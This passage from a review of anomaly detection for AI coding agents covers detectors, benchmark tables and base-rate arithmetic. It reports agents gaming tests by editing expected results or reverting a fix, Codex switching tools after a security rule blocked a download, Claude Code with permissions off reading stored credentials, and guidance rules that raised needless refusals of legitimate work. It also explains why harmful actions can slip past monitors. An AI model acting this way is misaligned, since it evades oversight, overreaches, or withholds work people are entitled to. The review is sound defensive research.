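
where *d* is a distance, *s*′ is the vector of a session that belongs to another task, and *R* is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. If a task is 0.4 from its own session and 0.9 from the other one, the first term is 0.5. Training pushes the other session away until it is at least 1 further from the task than the right one. The reconstruction term makes the network learn which steps normally occur together and in what order.

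Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal sessions and set aside another 1,015 to choose the settings. The table shows the final test results. The first column covers the anomalies written by GPT-5. The next two cover RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and Who&When, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems.

| Detector | F1, GPT-5 anomalies | Recall, RAS-Eval | Recall, Who&When | Time per session |
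|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | – | – | under 1 ms |
| One-class SVM | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as reviewer | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 892 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp as reviewer | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 557 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as reviewer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 735 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as reviewer | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 603 ms |

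Trajectory Guard was about as accurate as the better LLM reviewers and at least 17 times faster. It took 161 ms on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The reviewers were small or old models, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The speed advantage also matters less for a coding agent that takes several seconds per step, although a small local model is still cheaper to run after every action.

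The two external test sets contain only faulty sessions, so they can't measure false alarms. A detector that flagged every session would have a recall of 1.00 on both. On the GPT-5 test set, the reported precision and recall imply that Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of normal sessions.

Advani acknowledges that using anomalies written by GPT-5 makes the evaluation partly circular. The network learned only from normal sessions, but Advani chose the alert threshold that gave the highest F1 on other anomalies written by GPT-5. An operator without labelled anomalies couldn't choose a threshold this way.

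The inserted steps also made every anomalous session longer than the original, and Advani didn't test a detector that only counted steps. Naagarajan and Streif tested one on their customer-service agents, and it had an AUC of 0.72, well above that of text embeddings. Length may also help detect failures in coding sessions. In those analysed for *StateMirror*, failed runs averaged about 30 actions and successful ones about 16.

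When Advani trained the network only to match sessions to tasks, F1 on the validation data was 0.82. Training it only to reconstruct sessions gave 0.75, and training it to do both gave 0.92. The task therefore seems at least as useful as the structure of the session. Advani doesn't report a test with shuffled steps, which would have shown how much the order of the steps contributed.

Long sessions are the biggest obstacle to using Trajectory Guard for coding. Its F1 was 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps but 0.87 for sessions of more than ten, because the 128 numbers it uses to represent a session can't hold all the details of a long one. The agents in *SWE-Trail* took about 40 actions per session, and none of Advani's training data came from a collection of coding sessions.

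### Learning a fixed workflow

*TraceAegis* (October 2025), by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, describes a detector that learns explicit rules about the order of an agent's actions. One of the paper's test agents recommends hospital departments to patients. It first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then looks up which departments fit the symptoms, and finally fetches a checklist from each department.

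The detector uses normal sessions to assign each tool a level. The keyword tool comes first and gets level 1, and the recommendation tool gets level 2. Orthopaedics comes before psychiatry in some sessions and after it in others, so both departments' tools get level 3 and their order doesn't matter. The detector then splits each session into short units that follow the levels in order. A session for a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress produces two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

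Next, a language model extracts the conditions for each unit from the tools' inputs and outputs. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one session and arm pain did in another, the model combines the two cases into one rule. For each new session, the detector first checks whether the session's units have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions match. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

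The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for this agent, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar sequence of tools, and the rest had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. Judging from the reported accuracies, the test used 300 of the normal sessions, presumably leaving 1,000 to learn from. The table compares the F1 scores of five language models working alone and as part of TraceAegis.

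| Language model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

TraceAegis improved every model's results in both scenarios. For the purchasing agent, it found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. Familiar sequences with the wrong content were harder to detect, and the results depended more on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis found 130 of 150, while the model alone found 13. With Gemma, TraceAegis found only 64. The published figures also imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of normal clinic sessions with DeepSeek-V3 and 36% with Gemma.

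In the clinic test, removing the step that splits sessions into units reduced F1 from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3. Without this step, the language model combined conditions from visits to several departments into one muddled rule. Removing the learned conditions lowered F1 less, to 0.89 and 0.91 respectively.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on an agent that looks for security flaws in a technology company's code. This agent collects context, prepares it, analyses the code, verifies its findings by running the code and writes a report. A red team changed what the agent did, for example by making it write the report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. The researchers call this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is recall, because it covers only altered sequences. They don't report how many normal sessions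 TraceAegis flagged.

### Does this carry over to open-ended coding?

All three agents follow a fixed workflow. Even the one that reads code performs the same five stages each time. An agent that fixes bugs normally goes back and forth between reading, editing and testing, and TraceAegis has no good way to represent such loops.

Suppose the web shop's agent reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, edits again and then reads another file. TraceAegis would first place reading, editing and testing on three levels. The second edit comes after a test, so the algorithm moves testing up to the level of editing. The later read moves both up to the level of reading. With all three tools on one level, every unit is a single tool and the structural check accepts any order. Later sessions can't restore the three levels, because the algorithm only moves tools up.

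A coding agent does so much through the shell that an operator would also have to sort its commands into categories before learning their order. The learned conditions might still be useful, but nobody has shown this for TraceAegis on open-ended coding sessions.

Results from customer service agents also suggest caution. Naagarajan and Streif built a table of which tools followed each other in successful sessions, then scored new sessions mainly by the share of transitions missing from the table. This method had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.72 for counting steps. Most of these agents failed by stopping early, which need not produce an unusual transition, so the method might do better on other failures. A baseline built for one agent also did not work reliably for another, as one would expect from the differences between coding-agent configurations.

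An alternative is to compare two sessions on the same task. A tool by Shu and colleagues aligns two coding sessions and marks blocks of actions that have no match or appear in a different order. This doesn't require a fixed workflow, but a new bug usually has no earlier session to compare with.

Fixed-workflow detectors seem better suited to the parts of coding work that have a fixed order. The web shop's agents can explore the code in any order, but the tests should always come before the push to the live site. An operator could learn that sequence from past releases and ignore the order of everything else. For a single well-known requirement like this one, writing a rule by hand would be simpler.

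### When the score arrives

A session score is most useful before the harm is done. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes a classifier that needs the complete session, so it can't produce a score until after the last tool call. That is acceptable for an audit, but the web shop would learn about the untested release after customers had begun using it.

A detector that works during a session often needs some history first. The one in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) starts scoring at the 20th event. Single runs in the benchmark had only three to five calls, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. The detector was active for 61% of the events in these sessions, but only 10% in sessions of about 20 calls. The baseline runs of Claude Code in *AgentGuard*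 averaged about 22 tool calls, so a detector with the same delay would score only the end of a typical run.

Deciding which step should trigger an alert is also hard. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) points out that every step of a malicious session can contribute to the attack. Labelling every step as harmful would make a detector less useful for deciding when to intervene, but labelling the preparatory steps as harmless would understate the risk. The researchers therefore label only the steps that carry out the attack as harmful, and separately test whether the detector can predict later harmful steps.

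### Learning from sessions that went wrong

The detectors described so far learn what normal sessions look like. Other researchers start from faulty sessions, and some still call the result anomaly detection. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "anomaly" to mean a procedural error, however common. The error may be failing the task, taking unnecessary steps, or continuing when the task is already complete or impossible.

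To train a detector for such errors, Liu and colleagues built a dataset, TrajBench, from successful sessions on 13 tasks in five fields, including programming. They changed one step in each session, for example by inserting a needless loop or a wrong tool call, and had a language model write the rest. This produced 31,742 faulty sessions, which were paired with their originals for a total of 63,484. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of them and with its location in 94.5%.

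The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to classify sessions as normal or faulty and name the first faulty step. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.82 after training, compared with 0.70 for the untrained model and 0.68 for the untrained 8B version. The trained model also located and described the error in 54% of cases, while all the untrained models stayed below 10%. The comparison included no model larger than 8B, so it doesn't show how well a large current model would perform.

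Locating the faulty step is less informative when its position is predictable. In early experiments, models chose the right step number in about 71.5% of cases, often without identifying the error, so Liu and colleagues also required a matching description. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar problem in three sets of customer-service failures, where always naming the last step was correct in 67% to 96% of cases.

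Liu and colleagues also trained the model without any tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment, then tested it on those tasks. Macro-F1 was 0.83, almost the same as when training included them, but the model located only 38% of the errors instead of 53%. Detection therefore carried over to new tasks with the same kinds of inserted errors, but it might not carry over to real mistakes. A language model wrote the end of every faulty session but not of the normal ones, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise that model's writing.

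Procedural errors are also a poor guide to harm. Needlessly reading the same file twice is a procedural error, but uploading the customer table in one efficient step may not be. Agents in *SWE-Trail* repeated about seven reads per session. Some of these will have been necessary after an edit, but a strict detector of unnecessary steps could flag a large share of ordinary coding sessions. A detector that compared sessions with a baseline would treat the repeated reads as normal.

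*AgentGuard* (September 2026) uses real coding-agent failures instead of inserted ones. Its developers, Dai and Wang, analysed 461 failed sessions from 282 tasks and condensed them into 15 rules. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent should not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. One rule covers the agent that changed the expected result of a failing test. If the task is to fix the code, the agent must leave the test unchanged, fix the code and rerun the test, but it may change the expected result if the task is to correct the test.

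An operator could use such rules to check session records. AgentGuard instead selects the rules that fit the current request and adds them to the agent's instructions before it acts. It does not raise alerts or block actions, so its results measure how well the agent follows advice rather than how well a detector would find violations.

Dai and Wang tested this with Claude Code and the model Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks they had not used to write the rules. They ran each task three times with the rules and three times without, for 600 runs in total. Every task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

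| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Correct response to the planted problem | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Unnecessary refusal of legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules greatly reduced abnormal actions, such as breaking the limits of the task or making an unsupported claim. On 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal actions occurred both with and without the rules. The fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the increase in unnecessary refusals could not. Because every task contained a planted problem, the experiment doesn't show how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work.

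The human reviewers could also see which runs used the rules, and all the runs took place in one repository, the Python library Click. The 461 failures fit into 15 rules, which suggests that agents tend to repeat the same mistakes, at least on tasks designed to provoke them. These rules don't help an agent that makes a new kind of mistake, but a detector based on normal sessions could still flag the session if it looked unusual.

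## Unusual but harmless actions and the cost of false alarms

One of the six deletions of /tmp/build came from an agent that a developer had asked to free some disk space. No agent in that project had deleted a directory before, so an anomaly detector would flag the command even though it was harmless. A single alert like this takes someone only a few minutes to check. But harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small false positive rate can produce enough false alarms to make the alerts that matter hard to find.

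### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a company's coding agents take 100,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions, and it also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an action is harmful (*H*) once the detector has raised an alert (*A*):

P(*H*|*A*) = P(*H*) P(*A*|*H*) / [P(*H*) P(*A*|*H*) + P(not *H*) P(*A*|not *H*)]

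= (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009.

The detector's precision is 0.9%. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need 84 hours to review one day's alerts, or more than nine hours for each harmful action found.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an action is harmful start at 1 to 9,999, and an alert multiplies them by the recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9/0.01 = 90. An alert is strong evidence of harm, but it only raises the odds to about 1 to 111. Perfect recall would increase the factor to 100 and the odds to about 1 to 100. For half of the alerts to be real, the factor has to be 9,999, which at 90% recall requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions.

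| Harmful actions per day | False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

The detectors in earlier sections have false alarm rates far above those in the middle rows. SENTINEL's threshold for commands, the 95th percentile of harmless scores, would cause about 5,000 false alarms a day here. A rate as low as 0.009% is also hard to verify. If a tester scores 1,000 new harmless actions without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.009%, the tester would need about 33,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

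In the last row, the operator counts every mistaken action as a real case, and 1% of actions are mistaken. Precision rises to 48% with the same detector. But many mistakes look ordinary, such as deleting old build files unnecessarily, so an anomaly detector is unlikely to find 90% of them.

### Axelsson's small office

Axelsson (2000) applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's introductory example, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

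Axelsson's computer example is an office with a few dozen workstations and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. Axelsson then groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real.

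Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would already distrust a device if half its alarms were false. If that holds for people who monitor coding agents, even a false positive rate of 0.009% would be too high in the example above.

Axelsson also compared this requirement with published tests. Every system classed there as anomaly detection had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high, including Vaccaro and Liepins's detector, Wisdom and Sense. With the weaker systems, between one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would have been real. Three systems came close to the requirement. One, tested for the US defence research agency DARPA, searched for known attack patterns. The other two had learned from the system calls of a few Unix programs.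 Their results fit the explanation by Forrest and colleagues that a program's calls are regular because its code doesn't change, but a coding agent's actions lack this regularity.

Axelsson acknowledges that the office's intrusion rate is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable figure for coding agents either. The calculation also depends on what counts as one event. At 40 actions per session, the company's 100,000 actions make up 2,500 sessions. If the 10 harmful actions fall in different sessions, one session in 250 contains harm, compared with one action in 10,000. A session detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise 9 real alerts and 25 false ones a day, a precision of just over a quarter.

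This improvement requires the session detector to raise one-fortieth as many false alarms per action as the action detector did, since one false alarm per 100 sessions is one per 4,000 actions. It can do that only if a session contains evidence beyond its strangest single action, such as the lack of a test run before a push to the live site.

Monitoring more computers makes the problem worse, because harmless events usually increase faster than attacks. A Sophos monitoring platform processes over 800 billion events a day, according to the newsletter CyberMaterial. One false alarm per million events would mean over 800,000 false alarms a day. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) re-examines Axelsson's argument and concludes that researchers should analyse false positives as thoroughly as the attacks their detectors catch.

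### Why anomaly detection rarely left the laboratory

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies so seldom used machine learning to find network intrusions, despite many years of research and many good test results. One reason they gave is that errors do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed intrusion can do serious damage. Network traffic also varies so much that it is hard to define what is normal. Researchers had little realistic training data, and the public test sets were old and partly artificial, so a good score was weak evidence of performance on a live network.

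Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. The detector reports that some traffic differs from the baseline, and the operator has to work out what the traffic was, whether the organisation allows it, and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them. They recommend giving a detector a narrow task and studying what it responds to.

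Most of this applies to coding agents. Their work changes with every prompt, and a cosine distance of 0.39 doesn't show whether the user wanted the upload. But the operator of an agent has one advantage over a network operator in 2010, because the session usually contains the user's request and often the model's own explanation of what it is doing. An analyst can use these to look for the purpose of an action. However, the explanation can be wrong, and an anomaly score based only on the command doesn't take it into account.

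### Harmless anomalies as training data

In the Sophos study described earlier, Gelman and Bergeron ran three anomaly detectors on the company's command logs for January 2025 and used the false alarms to train an ordinary classifier.

Such a classifier needs labelled examples of both malicious and harmless commands. The harmless examples are usually frequent, simple commands because those are the easiest to label. The training data contains few long or complicated harmless commands, so the classifier tends to misclassify these as malicious. An anomaly detector finds the kinds of commands that this data lacks.

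The full-scale version processed 50 million unique commands a day. Its hand-designed features measured how random a command's text was, which special characters it contained and how common its tokens were. They also recorded suspicious patterns, such as disguised text or attempts to extract passwords. The cheaper version processed a daily sample of 4 million commands using Jina Embeddings V2, a model trained on code and commands. Many anomalies differed only in a parameter or variable name, so the researchers removed near-copies before o3-mini labelled the rest.

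Analysts then checked a full week of the labels by hand, and nearly 100% of the "benign" ones were correct. For the reason Axelsson gives, this isn't evidence that o3-mini could pick out the attacks. If one anomaly in 1,000 is malicious, a program that labels everything as benign is right 99.9% of the time. This hardly matters for Sophos's purpose, since a few wrong labels among many harmless examples do little damage.

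Gelman and Bergeron added the harmless anomalies to two sets of training data. The labels in the first set came from simple text rules. Those in the second also drew on customer data, past investigations and results from a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious programs. They tested the classifiers on commands from the three weeks after the training period and on an expert-labelled set drawn partly from incident investigations. The table gives the AUC for each.

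| Training data | Incident test | Following three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Combined sources | 0.6138 | 0.9979 |
| Combined sources and full-scale anomalies | 0.8935 | 0.9990 |
| Combined sources and embedding anomalies | 0.8063 | 0.9988 |
| Text rules | 0.7072 | 0.9988 |
| Text rules and full-scale anomalies | 0.7689 | 0.9990 |
| Text rules and embedding anomalies | 0.7077 | 0.9995 |

The large gain on the incident test hardly shows in the last column. A classifier that did little better than guessing on the experts' cases scored almost perfectly on the following weeks' commands, so an operator who had only the second result would have deployed a poor classifier.

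Gelman and Bergeron say that the method greatly reduced false positives, but they report only AUC values, not false positive rates. A detector with an AUC of 0.89 could still raise thousands of false alarms a day. They also report no result for a classifier trained with the same number of harmless commands picked at random, so some of the improvement may come from having more harmless examples.

Gelman presented a follow-up with Tamas Nyiri and Tibor Kristóf Lányi at a conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. According to Sophos's announcement, the team now gives the language model two kinds of prompt, one biased towards labelling a file malicious and the other towards labelling it benign. A file labelled benign under the first kind is very probably harmless, and a file labelled malicious under the second is very probably an attack. This would explain the team's high precision on both labels,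 although the announcement gives no figures.

An operator of coding agents could apply the same basic idea by training a classifier on false alarms that a person has reviewed, since each one is a labelled example of an unusual but harmless action. Sophos's logs date from a time when coding agents were still uncommon, so nobody knows yet how much this would help with coding agents.

### Coding agents that looked like intruders

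By the summer of 2026, coding agents were common enough on Sophos customers' computers to set off security alarms. *When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, 2026) analyses seven days of June data from software that monitors customers' Windows machines for suspicious behaviour. The software's rules describe things intruders do, and some rules block the action while others silently record it. The analysis covers rules that fired on activity started by an AI agent, and it counts each machine once, however often a rule fired there.

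The company sorts its rules by the tactics in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Rules against accessing stored passwords and other credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocking hits, and rules against running code in suspicious ways for 28.8%. Among the silent rules, the largest groups were those against evading security software (38.5%) and communicating with an attacker's server (34.0%). Agents make many network calls and start many other programs, and their commands can resemble an intruder's.

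The credential rule that fires most often is triggered when a process decrypts passwords or other login data saved by a browser. In one case, Claude Code was controlling a browser with GStack, a popular collection of add-on skills, and the skill decrypted the browser's data through PowerShell. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to fire. In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official Python website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When a rule blocked the download, Codex tried variations and, about ten minutes later, a different Windows tool, which another rule blocked. An analyst would normally take this persistence as a sign of a human intruder.

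Other cases are harder to classify. Claude Code, running with permission requests turned off, closed a user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not tell what the script was for. Whether these are false alarms depends on what the operator counts as a real case. The Claude Code user may have lost nothing, but someone who turns off permission requests to save time hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent read every saved password.

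The data come from one vendor's customers, one operating system and one week. The shares don't show how many machines were affected, and nobody can calculate a false positive rate without knowing how many machines ran agents. Each machine is counted once, so the data also don't show how many alerts an analyst would receive. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says that the shift "is not large yet".

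### What fixed rules say about human baselines

Sophos says that some of its rules used to fire almost exclusively on malicious activity. If so, harmless human users rarely did what those rules describe, and a baseline built from their activity would contain few examples of it. A detector that compared a coding agent with that baseline, using features that capture the same behaviour, would probably give those actions high anomaly scores even when the agent was doing ordinary work. This is an inference from the June data, which don't measure how an anomaly detector would perform because Sophos's rules do not compare actions with a baseline.

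The inference doesn't extend to an agent's other actions, because a rule that never fires on test runs or file edits doesn't show whether those actions are unusual for a person. It also doesn't hold for every human baseline. A company's developers may use built-in download tools far more often than the average Windows user, and a baseline of their commands would give such downloads lower anomaly scores.

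A fixed rule can lose precision when the population it is applied to changes. Suppose that in one week a rule fires on 10 machines that have intruders and one that doesn't, so 91% of its alerts are real. The company then installs coding agents on 500 machines, and 20 of those agents trigger the rule during normal work. With the same rule and the same number of intruders, only 10 of 31 alerts are now real, or 32%.

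Sophos also found this kind of false alarm among cases its staff had investigated. Its *Fake AI, real malware* (2026) reviews 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that were tagged for AI involvement. Of these, 25 (29%) involved harmless AI tools for developers that had set off behavioural detections. In another 34, an attacker had used AI or exploited interest in it, and in the remaining 27 an AI term had appeared only by chance.

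The 29% is also not a false positive rate, because it leaves out alerts that never became cases and agents that never raised an alert. Nearly all of the 34 confirmed cases involved attackers who offered fake versions of AI software. In two cases, a malicious software package ran on a customer's machine and Sophos couldn't determine whether a person or an agent had installed it. The data therefore include 25 false alarms about legitimate tools but hardly any examples of a legitimate coding agent doing harm.

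*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a larger count with a similar result. AI-related alerts in security teams' monitoring rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Only 5.8% were genuine risks, and 94.1% were noise. These figures are harder to interpret because "AI-related" can cover much more than coding agents, so they don't measure the precision of any particular detector.

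### Alert budgets and ranking

A detector with a precision of 0.9% can still be worth using in some settings. If reviewing an alert costs $10 in staff time, 112 alerts cost about $1,100 and uncover one harmful action on average. That is worth paying to prevent the loss of a customer database, but not to save a build directory. The calculation assumes that the analyst still recognises the harmful action after more than a hundred false alarms. Axelsson's evidence from power stations and paper mills gives reason to doubt this.

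Instead of using a fixed threshold, an operator can set an alert budget, which is the number of alerts people have time to review each day, and give reviewers that day's highest-scoring actions. Suppose, for the company with 100,000 actions a day, that the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold gives 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the average result for different budgets.

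| Alerts reviewed per day | Harmful actions found, out of 10 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,009 | 9.0 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 6.9 | 7% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 25% |
| 7 | 3.6 | about 50% |

Cutting the reviews from 1,009 to 20 saves 98% of the work and still finds five of the ten harmful actions. This hypothetical detector has an AUC of 0.995, well above most of those in earlier sections, but the analyst still has to accept either many false alarms or many missed cases.

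Real scores are unlikely to be so orderly, because the strangest harmless actions end up at the top of the list. In the cloud logs that Lin and colleagues studied, these included commands with long, complicated file names. If 20 such commands appear on the same day, they use up the whole budget. Removing near-copies before ranking, as Gelman and Bergeron did, prevents one odd habit from filling the list, but it could also hide a harmful command that differs from a harmless one by a single word.

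An alert budget also stays the same from day to day. With a budget of 20, the analyst reviews 20 harmless actions on a quiet day, and may miss an important 21st alert on a day when an agent goes badly wrong. Ranking a whole day's actions requires waiting until the day is over, which suits an audit but is too late to stop a coding agent from deleting a directory that morning.

### Waiting for more evidence

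*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a response between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Under what the paper calls a waiting-time policy, the operator doesn't respond to each signal immediately. Bayes' rule shows why a delay can help. Suppose one session in 10,000 has gone wrong, and a check of the session raises an alert with 90% probability if it has and 1% if it hasn't. After one alert, the chance that something is wrong is 0.9%. After alerts from two independent checks it is

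0.9² / (0.9² + 9,999 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.45.

For coding agents, the weak point of this calculation is its assumption that alerts are independent. An agent that starts a database migration after months of bug fixes will run many unfamiliar commands for the same harmless reason, so a second alert adds much less evidence of harm than the formula suggests. Two checks based on different information, such as the wording of a command and the server it contacts, would be closer to independent. Waiting for a second alert also gives a harmful session more time, and coding agents can take several steps in the time it takes a person to open an alert.

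### Baselines made for agents

Comparing agents with agents should remove the false alarms caused only by differences between agents and people. If the web shop's agents always try another download tool when one fails, a baseline built from their own sessions will include that pattern, and the detector will stop flagging it. But even if this cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, a much larger improvement than any test has shown for coding agents, the company would still get 100 false alarms a day and 9 real ones. New tasks, repositories and model versions would also keep producing harmless actions that don't appear in the agents' history.

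A baseline built from agent activity can also make risky actions look normal. If agents regularly decrypt saved browser logins to automate a website, the detector will give a low anomaly score to an agent that does the same on an attacker's instructions. Sophos wants some rules to make allowance for known agents, and others to keep raising alerts because the activity is risky whoever starts it.

The Hacker News, in its report on the June data, suggests relaxing the rules about running code when the parent process is a known agent, when the work stays in the agent's own directories, or when the download comes from a reputable source. It suggests keeping the rules about stored credentials in force for agents as well as people. The exceptions need to be narrow, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions still has the same parent process and may work in the same directories.

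## Harmful actions that look normal

The command `git revert HEAD` undoes the latest change to a project. The web shop's agents run this exact command whenever a release goes wrong. Suppose a developer asks an agent to get the failing tests to pass. A colleague has just stopped customers from using a discount code twice, and an old test still expects the second use to work. The agent reverts the colleague's change and the tests pass, but customers can reuse the code again and the shop loses money. Because this command is identical to the routine reverts, its distance from the baseline is zero.

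No threshold can catch this harmful revert without also flagging every harmless one, because they all have the same score. A longer history wouldn't help, because the score would still measure how unusual the command is, and the operator wanted to know whether it would do harm.

### From unusual to harmful

The argument against relying on anomaly scores alone has four steps:

1. An anomaly detector estimates how probable an action is under normal use.
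2. The operator wants to know how probable harm is, given the action and the task.
3. The probability of the action settles the probability of harm only if harm is rare under normal use and looks different from it.
4. With coding agents, harm is sometimes common and often looks ordinary.

Most detectors compute a distance or an error, not a probability, but operators still treat a large value as a sign that the action is improbable. The argument doesn't apply to operators who only want to know whether a model update has changed the agents' usual behavior, because they are interested in novelty itself.

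Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. For an action *x* and a task *t*, the odds of harm (*H*) are

P(*H*|*x*, *t*) / P(not *H*|*x*, *t*) = [P(*H*|*t*) / P(not *H*|*t*)] × [p(*x*|*H*, *t*) / p(*x*|not *H*, *t*)].

A baseline of mostly harmless actions can be used to estimate p(*x*|not *H*), the chance that a harmless action would look like *x*, usually averaged over all tasks. It contains almost no information about p(*x*|*H*, *t*), the chance that a harmful action during task *t* would look like *x*. The table uses invented figures to show why this matters, and assumes that one action in 10,000 is harmful.

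| Action | Share of harmless actions | Share of harmful actions | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log in a randomly named directory | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Upload the customer table | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 33% |
| Revert the latest change | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |

Reading the log and uploading the table are equally rare in normal use, so they get the same anomaly score, but the upload is over 3,000 times as likely to be harmful. The revert is 1,000 times as common as reading the log but ten times as likely to be harmful.

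Anomaly scores would rank actions correctly if harmful actions were spread evenly over everything an agent could do. Then p(*x*|*H*, *t*) would be the same for every action, and the rarest actions would be the most suspicious. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, mention that Bishop interpreted density-based detection this way, as a comparison between normal data and a uniform distribution. The assumption fits coding agents poorly, because their harmful actions use the same shell, version control and project scripts as the rest of their work.

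### A perfect model of normal behaviour

More data improves the estimate of what is normal. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even an exact estimate can't guarantee anomaly detection. Their argument is about probability density, which is probability per unit of whatever the detector measures, so it depends on the scale. If a function *f* converts a measurement *x* into an equivalent measurement *z*, and its slope at *x* is *f*′(*x*), then

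p(*z*) = p(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|.

Suppose 90% of the agents' uploads are between 0 and 10 megabytes and 10% are between 10 and 1,000, spread evenly within each range. One detector records the size, *x*, in megabytes. Another records the natural logarithm of *x*, which has a slope of 1/*x*, so its density at each size is the first detector's density multiplied by *x*.

| Upload | Density per megabyte | Density on the logarithmic scale |
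|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MB | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 500 MB | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The large upload's density is about 900 times lower than the small upload's when size is measured in megabytes, but almost six times higher on the logarithmic scale, so which upload looks unusual depends on the scale. Both detectors have the exact distribution, and an operator could convert either scale into the other without losing information. If a detector recorded each upload's percentile instead, all uploads would have the same density and none would look unusual.

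Le Lan and Dinh propose that a detector with unlimited data should reach the same verdict whichever equivalent description of the data it uses. They prove that density-based detectors can violate this principle because, under mild conditions, an invertible change to a single coordinate can give every point any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, another change can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. So even if the embeddings of normal commands followed a perfect bell curve, harmful commands might not lie at its edge.

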